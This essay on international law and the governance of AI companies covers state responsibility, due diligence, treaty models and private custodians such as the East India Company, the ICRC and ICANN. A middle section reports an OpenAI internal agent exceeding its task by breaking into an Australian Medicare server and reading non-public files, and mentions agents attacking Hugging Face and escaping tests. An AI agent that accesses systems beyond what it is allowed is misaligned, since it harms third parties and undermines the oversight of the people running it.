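Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the Americans had armed, trained and paid. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for their abuses of civilians, because even general control over a dependent force did not prove that Washington had directed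 those abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organized armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in a 2007 judgment.

The US government's influence over the laboratories in 2026 falls well short of that. Officials persuaded OpenAI to limit one release and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but neither step gave them control over what a company's systems did in a particular test.

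The test also means that a state may avoid responsibility for an AI agent's actions by having a contractor run it. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites or running code. Suppose an intelligence service hires a laboratory to collect public data about a foreign port, and the laboratory's agent breaks into a hospital's network on the way. Article 8 applies only if the state controlled the specific operation and the wrongful act was an integral part of it, so a break-in that nobody ordered may well fall outside the article. If the intelligence service had run the agent itself, the state would probably be responsible under Article 7, because a state answers for its own organs even when they exceed their instructions. A government worried about unpredictable software therefore has a legal reason to let a contractor run it.

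Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice treated it from then on as the act of Iran. The United States would likewise adopt a company's conduct if the president declared its AI agent's break-in at a foreign weapons laboratory to be American policy and kept the files. Declining to condemn the company would not count as adopting its conduct.

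State ownership of a company's shares or assets does not determine whether the company's acts count as the state's. If an AI laboratory became a government department, it would be an organ of the state, and the state would be responsible for everything it did in that role, but a state-owned company that continued to sell chatbots might still be acting only for itself.

### A private smelter and a public duty

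Even when a private act is not attributable to a state, the state may have failed in its own duty of due diligence. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to other states from its territory.

In 1923, assassins on Greek soil killed the Italian chairman and several members of a commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations asked a group of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. They answered that a state is responsible only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and bring the criminal to justice. The International Law Commission still cites their answer.

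The *Corfu Channel* case added a duty to warn. Two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The court also let Britain prove that knowledge by inference, since a victim usually cannot collect evidence on another state's territory.

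The best-known case about a company concerns the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company's lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Fumes from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged land in Washington State, and the United States complained to the Canadian government. The arbitration record, *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), contains the convention the two governments signed in 1935 to settle the matter.

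Canada promised to "cause to be paid" $350,000 for all the damage before 1932, which allowed it to get the money from the company. An American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrator would decide whether there had been later damage, what Canada owed for it and how the smelter should operate in future. They could send investigators onto the properties where the United States claimed damage.

The arbitrators inspected the valley and the plant in the first week of July 1937, then heard evidence for months. In 1938 they awarded another $78,000 for damage from 1932 to 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental agreements. They found the data too poor for a permanent decision about the future, so the governments gave them until the end of 1940 to study the problem under temporary rules.

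The final award, in 1941, held that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, this applies when "the case is of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. The arbitrators required the smelter to stop causing damage and gave Canada the duty of ensuring that it complied.

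Canada did not own the smelter and had not told the company to pollute, but it could regulate the plant and certainly knew about the fumes by 1935. The Trail Smelter case therefore supports the idea that a state can have obligations to its neighbours for the conduct of a private company it can control. The same power over a company would let a state act as steward of AI it does not own.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The arbitrators noted that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility", so they did not have to decide what it would have owed if it had refused to sign. The convention also told them to apply American law as well as international law. And the pollution was much easier to trace than most AI incidents, because the plant's location was known and the governments could install automatic sulphur dioxide recorders along the valley.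 An AI agent's victim may see only some strange requests to a server, while the records that explain them belong to the company.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

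OpenAI had assigned medical spending research to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

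The company recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs begun after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. Staff did not see the message until the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

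OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer for the breach and apologized to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon said that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

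The International Law Commission lists an apology among the remedies for a state's wrongdoing, along with acknowledging the breach and expressing regret. Kwon offered something very similar on behalf of a company, OpenAI. It was worth having, and OpenAI also promised to notify affected parties at once in future. But Australian politicians could not easily compel an executive in San Francisco to attend, and their government also wanted American AI companies to invest in the country.

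The government set up a task force and began considering whether the agent had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report AI incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. The parliamentary committee does not appear to have published a final report by the end of November, so the fullest later findings are in the released documents. These findings are mostly about delays, including some by Australia itself. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

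Under the rules of attribution, the United States almost certainly owed Australia nothing. There is no evidence that American officials ordered the research or directed the run, OpenAI was not exercising governmental authority, and Washington did not adopt the break-in as its own. Even if a US agency had run the agent, Australia would have had to show that reading these files breached an international obligation, and governments disagree about when intruding on a foreign computer without causing much damage violates sovereignty.

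Australia has a slightly better argument under due diligence, since the United States could have required laboratories to keep the agents they were testing away from other people's systems. The United States could not defend itself by saying that Congress had passed no such law, because under Article 32 a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of its international duties.

But this argument also has serious weaknesses. OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks, and there is no public evidence that American officials knew of the danger in June. The harm was probably also too small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and Services Australia rated it low. It is also unsettled whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. France and Germany have said it does,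 while American and British officials have doubted it.

If American officials had learned of the breach in August and kept quiet, Australia could have compared them to Albania, which failed to warn ships about mines in its waters. Nothing public suggests that they did, or that Australia has made a claim against the United States. The next case may be harder for the United States to dismiss. After the disclosures of 2026, it could hardly claim to have no reason to expect agents to escape from tests, and a break-in that shut down a foreign hospital would meet any reasonable standard of serious harm.

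### What space law and chemical weapons law would add

Governments can agree to stricter rules than these, because Article 55 lets special rules of international law take precedence. Two treaties set such rules for private companies in quite different ways.

During negotiations over space law in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states. The United States wanted to allow companies too, and AT&T's Telstar satellite was in orbit by July 1962. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed companies to operate in space but made states answer for them. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and must authorize and continually supervise those companies. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory for it is liable for damage the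 object does to other states or their people. A 1972 convention removed the need to prove fault when the damage is on the ground.

A similar treaty for AI would have these effects:

1. A state would be responsible for its companies' frontier AI activities as if its own agencies had carried them out, without any test of effective control.
2. A laboratory would need a licence to train or run a model above an agreed threshold. Officials would have to supervise it for as long as the work continued, including during internal tests.
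3. A state would pay for damage abroad from a model that its companies had developed or run. A second state that hosted the servers could also be liable.

This would have made the United States responsible for OpenAI's agent on 18 June if the treaty also prohibited unauthorized access to other countries' systems. Inspecting models shortly before release, as the voluntary arrangement of that month envisaged, would not have been enough supervision, because the agent was never released to the public. There might have been little or no compensation, because space law defines damage as death, injury, harm to health or damage to property, and it is doubtful that reading a list of files qualifies. An AI treaty would need to cover the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the system.

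Published weights would be a bigger problem. A launching state stays liable for a satellite even after its owner sells it to a foreign buyer. On the same principle, China would be liable for anything anyone in the world did with a model that a Chinese company had published. A government that accepted this would have to ban publication, so negotiators would probably have to limit liability to models that companies run themselves.

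When states agreed in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to answer for private activity in space, they took on little extra liability, because governments then carried out nearly all space activity. Making the same promise for AI would expose the United States to claims arising from an industry that private investors built. It could pass much of the cost on to AI companies, as it already does with launch companies by requiring them to insure against third-party claims.

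Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a state must regulate its chemical companies but is not liable for everything they do. Article VII requires each state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Each state must also set up a national authority to deal with the international inspectorate. Article VI requires states to declare industrial plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts and open them to routine inspection. Managed-access rules let companies protect trade secrets during inspections.

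Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and held in types and quantities that fit that use. This focus on purpose is a promising way to handle dual use in AI, since the same model can repair a software flaw or exploit it.

For AI, each state would have to ban listed uses, such as unauthorized attacks on computer systems, and punish companies and individuals who broke the ban. The law would also need to punish companies that failed to contain their agents, because an agent may break into a system without anyone intending it. Laboratories would declare large data centres, training runs and serious incidents to a national authority, which would pass the required information to an international body. That body's inspectors could then visit the sites and examine the test records. If a laboratory still broke the rules,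 the state would have to investigate and prosecute, but it would not automatically owe the victim compensation.

Under this model, the United States would have been in breach over Medicare only if it had failed to pass the laws, make the declarations or admit the inspectors. Australia would probably have heard about the incident sooner, although that depends on OpenAI finding it sooner, since declarations don't help with an incident the company has overlooked.

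| Rule | When the home state is responsible | What it must do in advance | Result for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| General international law | The company acted for the state, or the state failed to take reasonable steps against serious harm | Take reasonable steps once it knows, or should know, of the danger | Probably nothing owed |
| Space treaty rule for AI | Its company broke the treaty, or a model its company ran did damage abroad | License and continually supervise laboratories | The United States responsible, with little compensation |
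| Chemical weapons rule for AI | It failed to legislate, declare or allow inspection | Criminalize misuse, collect declarations and admit inspectors | The United States responsible only for its own failures |

The space rule is better for victims, who could claim against a government without having to prove what happened inside a company. The chemical rule is better at finding dangerous activity before it does harm, but verification would be much harder for AI than for chemicals. An inspector can measure tonnes of a chemical and compare them with a plant's books. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, but inspectors could learn little about what a company's agents did from the amount it used. Giving inspectors access to model weights would also create another way for someone to steal them.

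A treaty could combine the two rules. A state that had to pay for accidents abroad would have a strong reason to inspect its laboratories properly.

### Whether a government can promise for its companies

States already promise to report accidents at private nuclear plants. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to warn others of a radioactive release that could affect them, even if a private company owns the facility. The United States can keep this promise because operators of American reactors must report an emergency to the nuclear regulator within about an hour.

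The United States and China announced a comparable arrangement for AI after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are almost identical, though the White House refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and the Chinese government uses "AI".

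The United States and China had already tried to discuss AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed officials in both countries.

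For the planned US-China AI incident channel to work, each government first has to find out what its companies' systems have done. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

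If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have covered the breach but Chan's would not have. Even under Triolo's, Washington would have had nothing to report for about two months, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. A reporting law would therefore have to cover internal tests and require laboratories to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

The United States has no such federal law. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee, but it creates no enforceable requirements, according to the Indian news agency IANS. American officials would depend on a company choosing to tell them about an embarrassing failure, even though the company would know that they might pass the news to Beijing.

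China is probably better placed to demand information from its laboratories, because the Party has influence over them. It already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly, but those rules are meant for organizations under attack and may not cover a laboratory whose own agent attacks somebody else. Beijing also could not report on what published Chinese models do when people run them in other countries, because neither it nor the developer would know.

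If Chinese officials warned that an American AI agent was inside a power company's network, the US government would have to find out within hours whose it was. It would need contacts at every laboratory and cloud host, the right to see their records, and the authority to order a company to stop a run and preserve the evidence. The export order against Fable gave officials no such power over a laboratory's own tests.

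The United States can already promise to pass on what it knows. It could promise to learn about serious incidents promptly if Congress required companies to monitor and report them. It cannot honestly guarantee that no American company's agent will enter a Chinese system, since the companies cannot guarantee that themselves. The announced channel seems to involve only the first of these promises.

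Sharing even incident reports with a rival is awkward, because a good report might reveal a new capability or a flaw that the rival could exploit. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A law requiring laboratories to report would also need to specify what officials may pass on, or companies would have a strong reason to write vague reports.

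The US and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in May, IANS reported. In September they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, at a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Shortly before Trump travelled to China that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

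Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Bessent present. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of greater cooperation on AI, based on the Chinese account, but no major breakthrough. There is no clear public sign that the AI dialogue held a separate session. Without one, the November deadline was met only if the leaders' own conversation counts as the exchange. The two governments do not seem to have announced how large an incident must be before either is obliged to call the other.

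## Private bodies that states have recognized as custodians

OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee for the Medicare breach. The committee listened because OpenAI had the records and the model, but no treaty or statute had given the company a role. Some other private bodies do have such a role. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss association, can visit prisoners of war because the Geneva Conventions give it that right. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, oversees the internet's domain name system. Before either existed, the English East India Company ruled much of India with its own army.

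### Power, authority and standing

Hall and Biersteker distinguish authority from power by its legitimacy in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, the introduction to their 2002 book. A body has authority when it publicly claims a right to decide and the people subject to it publicly accept, without coercion, that they ought to comply. No government has to take part. If doctors in many countries follow a private association's guidelines because they trust its experts, the association has authority over them even if it cannot punish anyone.

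Recognized standing is harder to get than authority of this kind because it depends above all on states. Hall and Biersteker allow consent to come from apathy as well as from persuasion or trust. They also cite the economist Susan Strange, who thought that unchallenged private power gains an implicit legitimacy. This seems too generous a test of standing. A silent government may approve of a company's power, but it may also have failed to notice it or be waiting for a better time to object.

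In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two ways in which private bodies come to make rules for others. In the first, states delegate the job to them. In the second, which she calls entrepreneurial authority, private bodies write their own rules and persuade others to adopt them. Her summary of the book in The Regulatory Review gives an example of each from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments let private firms check carbon-offset projects and had a treaty secretariat oversee those firms. Two non-governmental organizations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules for companies' emissions, while governments were still arguing about emissions trading.

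Green expects delegation when powerful states agree and a strong international organization can screen and monitor the private agents. When states disagree or the organization is weak, entrepreneurs are more likely to make the rules themselves. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, she found that delegation was persistent but limited, and that states kept careful control of the bodies they used. Most entrepreneurial rules had appeared in the two decades before she wrote, and their number was growing quickly.

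Her second category is wide enough to include Walmart's sustainability standards, which suppliers must meet or lose Walmart as a customer. A small supplier has little more choice than Anthropic had when Lutnick's letter arrived, so on Hall and Biersteker's definition this looks more like power than authority. Even where adoption is voluntary, it shows only that other people follow the entrepreneur's rules, and states may still give the entrepreneur no role.

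Swati Srivastava, a political scientist at Purdue University, doubts that public and private bodies can be separated so neatly. In *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, she contrasts "Idealized Sovereignty", the doctrine that a single public authority is supreme and indivisible, with "Lived Sovereignty", the practice of governing through mixtures of public and private bodies. Some mixtures rest on formal contracts, some on membership of elite networks, and some on deals that neither side publicizes. Her example of a contractual mixture is Blackwater, the security firm that guarded American diplomats in Iraq. On Christmas Eve 2006, a drunken Blackwater contractor shot and killed a guard of the Iraqi vice president. He lost his job and $2,000 but flew home without facing charges, whereas an American soldier would have faced a court martial.

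Du Pont's work at Hanford fits this description well, as would a laboratory's sale of a model to the Pentagon. But calling an arrangement a hybrid doesn't settle who is responsible for it, and Srivastava herself thinks responsibility tends to disappear in hybrids because the law assumes a single public authority. To determine a private custodian's standing, it helps to ask who granted its role, what rights and duties came with it, whom it answered to, and how the role could end.

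### Are technology companies sovereign in digital space?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, has argued since 2021 that the world is becoming "technopolar", with technology companies exercising the kind of power that once belonged to states. He applied the idea to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, Inflection. The argument in Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI power paradox* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

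1. Whoever sets and enforces the rules in a domain, without anyone else being able to do so effectively, has sovereign power there.
2. Outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who has access to them and how people may use them. They alone understand most of what they are building.
3. Governments move too slowly to take over these decisions.
4. So the companies have sovereign power over AI, and any agreement that leaves them out will fail.

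They conclude that companies should attend international summits on AI and sign the agreements. But they do not want companies to have the rights and privileges of states, and they concede that technology firms may lack sovereignty "in the traditional sense". Suleyman had an obvious interest in firms like his being included, although the article discloses his position and calls for binding regulation.

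The second step was a fair description of 2023, and much of it still holds. The third has proved less accurate. Bremmer and Suleyman expected a few businesses to determine AI's path for at least the next few years "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do". Less than three years later, Anthropic took its best models offline because of Lutnick's letter. A sovereign does not normally take such orders from an official in another organization.

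The first step has a deeper problem, because controlling a market is different from being sovereign. A company's control over its customers depends on property rights, contracts and courts, which a state provides and can change. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites a paper in which Coroado concludes that big technology companies are unlikely to replace states, because those with economic power do not necessarily aim to replace political power and may be unable to. Coroado also warns that rich companies can sometimes capture or ignore the governments meant to regulate them. This seems right, and it is worrying even if the companies are not sovereign. A company that captures its regulator does so because it still needs the regulator's authority.

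Louis Pauly, a contributor to Hall and Biersteker's book, makes a similar point about finance. He thinks markets are a tool of state policy and that governments take back regulatory power when markets fail, because citizens blame governments for financial crises and vote accordingly. Bremmer could reply that a government can take back only what it knows how to run. Bank supervisors understood banks fairly well in 2008, whereas officials depend on the laboratories for much of what they know about AI.

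The dispute is partly about two meanings of sovereignty, which Srivastava and Bullock (2024) help to separate in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*. Sovereignty is an institution open only to states, but it is also the practice of doing what sovereigns do, and states often need companies for that. India, for example, says it must have its own "sovereign AI", and the American chip maker Nvidia presents its products as essential to any such project. Bremmer and Suleyman have a good case about the practice, but companies have gained little standing in the institution. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in March 2024, it encouraged the private sector to obey the law, as Chesterman (2026) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns*, but did not invite companies to sign anything.

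### The East India Company

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, compares the power of today's technology giants to that of the East India Company in the early nineteenth century. He grants that they lack its army and its share of trade, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The company is also a useful precedent because it was a profit-seeking firm that held something dangerous with a state's formal approval.

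Queen Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its first charter in 1600. The charter let the company license trade with the East Indies, make laws that did not conflict with England's, and punish offenders. Later charters let it raise its own forces, make peace with non-Christian rulers, govern Bombay and mint money. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, uses the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 to trace how the company understood these powers.

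The East India Company held grants from the English Crown and also traded in India by permission of the Mughal emperors. In 1765, after its army had conquered Bengal, it obtained from the emperor the right to collect the province's taxes. The directors told their agents to take Mughal grants only in the company's name, not the English nation's, so that the English government would have no claim to them.

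The historian Philip Stern argues in *The company-state* that the company was already a kind of state in the century before it acquired large territories, an early modern form of colonial government and not just a merchant. In a lawsuit of 1683–84 against an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, the company claimed credit for the forts, forces and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. It won, but the court based the company's monopoly on the king's authority. The court also remarked that nearly a century of possession would "in time give a right".

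The directors came to agree with that remark. When they petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they appealed to their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but by the time they fought Parliament's plans for supervision in the 1770s, they spoke only of rights. Srivastava calls this change a "sovereign awakening", meaning that the company no longer regarded its authority as lent by the state. In 1769 the government had to ask the company whether a royal naval commander could vote on its councils in India. The directors allowed him a say only on war and peace, and only when the king's own forces were involved.

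A financial crisis at the East India Company gave Parliament the chance to assert control over it. The company had agreed in the 1760s to pay the state £400,000 a year, but it soon needed a loan of roughly £1.5 million. In return for the loan, Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which put a governor-general over the company's Indian territories. Parliament also resolved that the company's military and civil powers belonged "of right" to the state. Pitt's India Act of 1784 added a board of six government commissioners to supervise the company and ordered it to stop pursuing conquests.

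This supervision worked poorly at first. A letter and its reply took about ten months to travel between London and Bengal, so a governor could start and end a war before anyone in London objected. When the directors had to make the cuts the 1784 Act required, they admitted that they often could not tell what the posts in India were worth. They left the first draft of the cuts to Warren Hastings, the governor-general whose administration Parliament was trying to control. The company's territory kept growing for decades after Parliament forbade it to seek more.

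Edmund Burke, who led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, argued in a 1783 speech that power over other people is a trust, that whoever holds it must account for its use, and that the trust should end if the holder abandons its purpose. At the trial, which opened in 1788, he called the East India Company a "subordinate sovereign power". It was sovereign over the people it governed and subordinate to the country that had entrusted it with governing them. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but by then Parliament had spent seven years treating the company's conduct as a matter within its authority.

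The East India Company's shareholders could vote out its directors and Parliament could change its charter, but the people under its rule in India could do little except rebel. During the famine of 1769–70, the company kept collecting taxes while enormous numbers of Bengalis starved.

Parliament ended the company's trade in 1833 but left it to govern India. After the rebellion of 1857, which began among the company's Indian soldiers, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. A secretary of state who answered to Parliament replaced the directors. The company remained a legal entity until 1874.

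Scholars disagree about why the company lost its role. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, say that company-states like this one lost their usefulness and legitimacy as European states grew stronger and people came to see public and private affairs as separate. The abstract of a journal article Sharman co-wrote emphasizes growing geopolitical competition more. On both accounts, rulers had used companies because they wanted distant empires but could not afford to run them. Srivastava adds that the English state also reacted to a company that claimed its own authority.

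Her evidence for that claim is strong, and it explains why the argument in the 1770s was so bitter, but it explains the timing of Parliament's actions less well. Parliament acted in 1773 because the company was nearly bankrupt and in 1858 because its army had mutinied. For the 85 years in between, it tolerated a supervised company. A state that depends on a private custodian may put up with a great deal until the custodian fails in a way it cannot ignore.

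### The Red Cross committee

Five citizens of Geneva founded the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1863 without a charter. One of them, the businessman Henry Dunant, had already published a book about wounded soldiers left to die after the battle of Solferino. The five persuaded governments to send delegates to Geneva that year, and in 1864 the Swiss government hosted the conference that adopted the first Geneva Convention. The treaty protected the wounded and the people who cared for them but did not mention the committee.

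The International Committee of the Red Cross was helping prisoners of war long before states formally recognized that work. During the First World War, it ran an agency that kept files on about two million prisoners and passed news of them to their families. States gave it a place in treaty law in 1929, when the convention on prisoners of war let it propose a central information agency. In Green's terms, it began as an entrepreneur, and states later delegated to it some of what it was already doing.

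The rights of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) come mainly from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every UN member state has joined. In a war between states, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and speak to them without witnesses. In a civil war, it may offer its services to both sides, though neither has to accept. The UN General Assembly made it an observer in 1990, a status then very unusual for a private body, and Switzerland agreed in 1993 to treat it much like an international organization, with immunity from Swiss courts. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that ICRC staff did not have to testify about what they had seen.

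In return, the ICRC has to be neutral, impartial and independent, and it usually keeps what it finds confidential. This bargain gets its delegates into prisons that would be closed to journalists, but it can go badly wrong. In October 1942, when the committee's members had information about the deportation and killing of Jews, they considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians and decided against it. The ICRC has since acknowledged this as a grave failure. It was cautious partly because the treaties of the time gave it rights concerning prisoners of war but almost none concerning civilians. States responded in 1949 by extending its role to civilians, which gave it more formal authority than it had before the failure.

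It is unclear to whom the International Committee of the Red Cross answers. It is still a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, and the members of its governing assembly, all Swiss citizens, choose their own successors. Governments meet it at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which adopts the statutes of the wider movement but cannot dismiss the committee's members. Donor governments have more leverage because they supply most of its budget, and a funding shortfall in 2023 forced it to make deep cuts.

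A single government can quite easily end the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross on its own territory. Ethiopia ordered the committee out of the Somali region in 2007, accusing it of helping rebels, which the committee denied. A state holding prisoners of war has a weaker legal position, because the Third Geneva Convention lets it reject particular delegates but not refuse visits altogether. In practice it can still refuse them, and the committee has no means of forcing it to comply. States would have to rewrite the conventions to abolish the committee's role everywhere.

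### ICANN and the root of the internet

To find a website, a computer starts from the root zone, a short file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. If a top-level domain disappeared from this file, websites and email addresses that used it would gradually become unreachable for most people.

Jon Postel, an engineer in California, coordinated these lists for years under American government contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the root servers, the machines that publish the file, to take their copy from his computer instead of the one the government had approved. They did so because they trusted him. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, told him to reverse this, and he did, describing the change as a test. Postel had plenty of authority in Hall and Biersteker's sense, but he did not have standing to decide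 who controlled the root.

ICANN took over the job later that year. The Commerce Department gave it the role, first by agreement and then by contract, and kept the right to review each change to the root zone before Verisign, a private company, entered it. Other governments disliked this arrangement because it put one country in charge of something everyone used. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made it even harder to defend.

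In March 2014 the department announced it would give up its role if the internet's users, companies and engineers could agree on a replacement. The new arrangement had to keep the system secure, stable and open, and the department said it would reject any plan to replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organization. Senator Ted Cruz opposed the transfer, and four American states sued to stop it. A federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

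The United States therefore mainly stopped supervising the powers ICANN already had, rather than giving it new ones. ICANN's own rules now provide the checks. The Empowered Community, a body representing several groups of participants, can remove directors and reject budgets. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board needs a 60 percent vote to reject the committee's unanimous advice. The rules limit ICANN to technical coordination and bar it from regulating what people say online.

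Ukraine tested those limits in February 2022, after Russia invaded, by asking ICANN to revoke .ru and other Russian domains. ICANN refused within days, saying that its role was to keep the internet working and that it had to stay neutral. If it had agreed, governments would have had a reason to seek control of the root to use against their enemies, and China and Russia would have had a much stronger argument for moving it to the United Nations.

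American authorities still have some power over ICANN because it is a California nonprofit. In 2020 a private equity firm wanted to buy the registry that runs .org, which many charities use, for more than $1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's nonprofits, urged ICANN to reject the deal, and two weeks later it did. ICANN could also lose its role without action by any court or government. The twelve organizations that operate the root servers publish ICANN's file voluntarily, and Postel's test showed that they could switch to another.

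| Question | East India Company | Red Cross committee | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the role? | The English Crown, later Parliament; in India, also the Mughal emperor | Its founders began the work; states wrote it into treaties from 1929 | The US government, which gave up supervision in 2016 |
| What rights and duties came with it? | Trade monopoly, courts, taxes and an army; few enforceable duties before 1773 | Access to prisoners and a right to offer help; must be neutral and impartial | Coordinates the internet's names; must keep them stable and not regulate content |
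| To whom did it answer? | Shareholders, and increasingly Parliament; hardly at all to the people it ruled | Its own assembly, with pressure from donors and host governments | Its community of participants, American courts and California's attorney general |
| How could the role end? | Parliament could change or end the charter, and took over its rule in 1858 | A state can obstruct it locally; ending it everywhere needs a new treaty | The community can replace its board or move the work; server operators can follow another root |

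### The conditions for acceptance

Three bodies are a small sample, and historians remember them because states did accept them. Still, they have enough in common to suggest five conditions:

1. States need the work done, and cannot do it themselves or do not trust one another to do it.
2. A government, or a group of them, accepts the role in a form that others can read, such as a charter, a treaty or a contract.
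3. The role has limits, and the body keeps to them.
4. Someone outside the body can find out what it is doing and correct it.
5. States or other participants have a way to end the role or give it to somebody else.

The East India Company met the first two conditions for most of its existence. It broke the third when it used its trading charter to build an empire, and for a long time Parliament could not satisfy the fourth because it knew too little about events in India. ICANN meets all five fairly well. The International Committee of the Red Cross is weak on the fourth because it chooses its own members and keeps much of its work confidential. States accept this because it is neutral and has no weapons.

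The committee's case suggests that these conditions partly trade off. Governments ask for less oversight when a body could do them little harm. If the committee misuses its access to a prison, it can embarrass a government or betray a prisoner, and the government can then expel it. Nobody with the power to object would let a company choose its own board and keep its reports secret if it commanded 50,000 soldiers, as Robert Clive said the East India Company did in 1769.

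None of the five conditions strictly requires a body to be non-profit. The East India Company paid dividends for most of its existence, Verisign, a listed company, still maintains the root zone file, and private firms own nuclear reactors under licence. Profit matters more when people have to trust a body whose work nobody can easily check. A prisoner's family would be slow to trust a Red Cross that sold information, and the proposed sale of the .org registry alarmed charities, which expected the new owner to raise prices.

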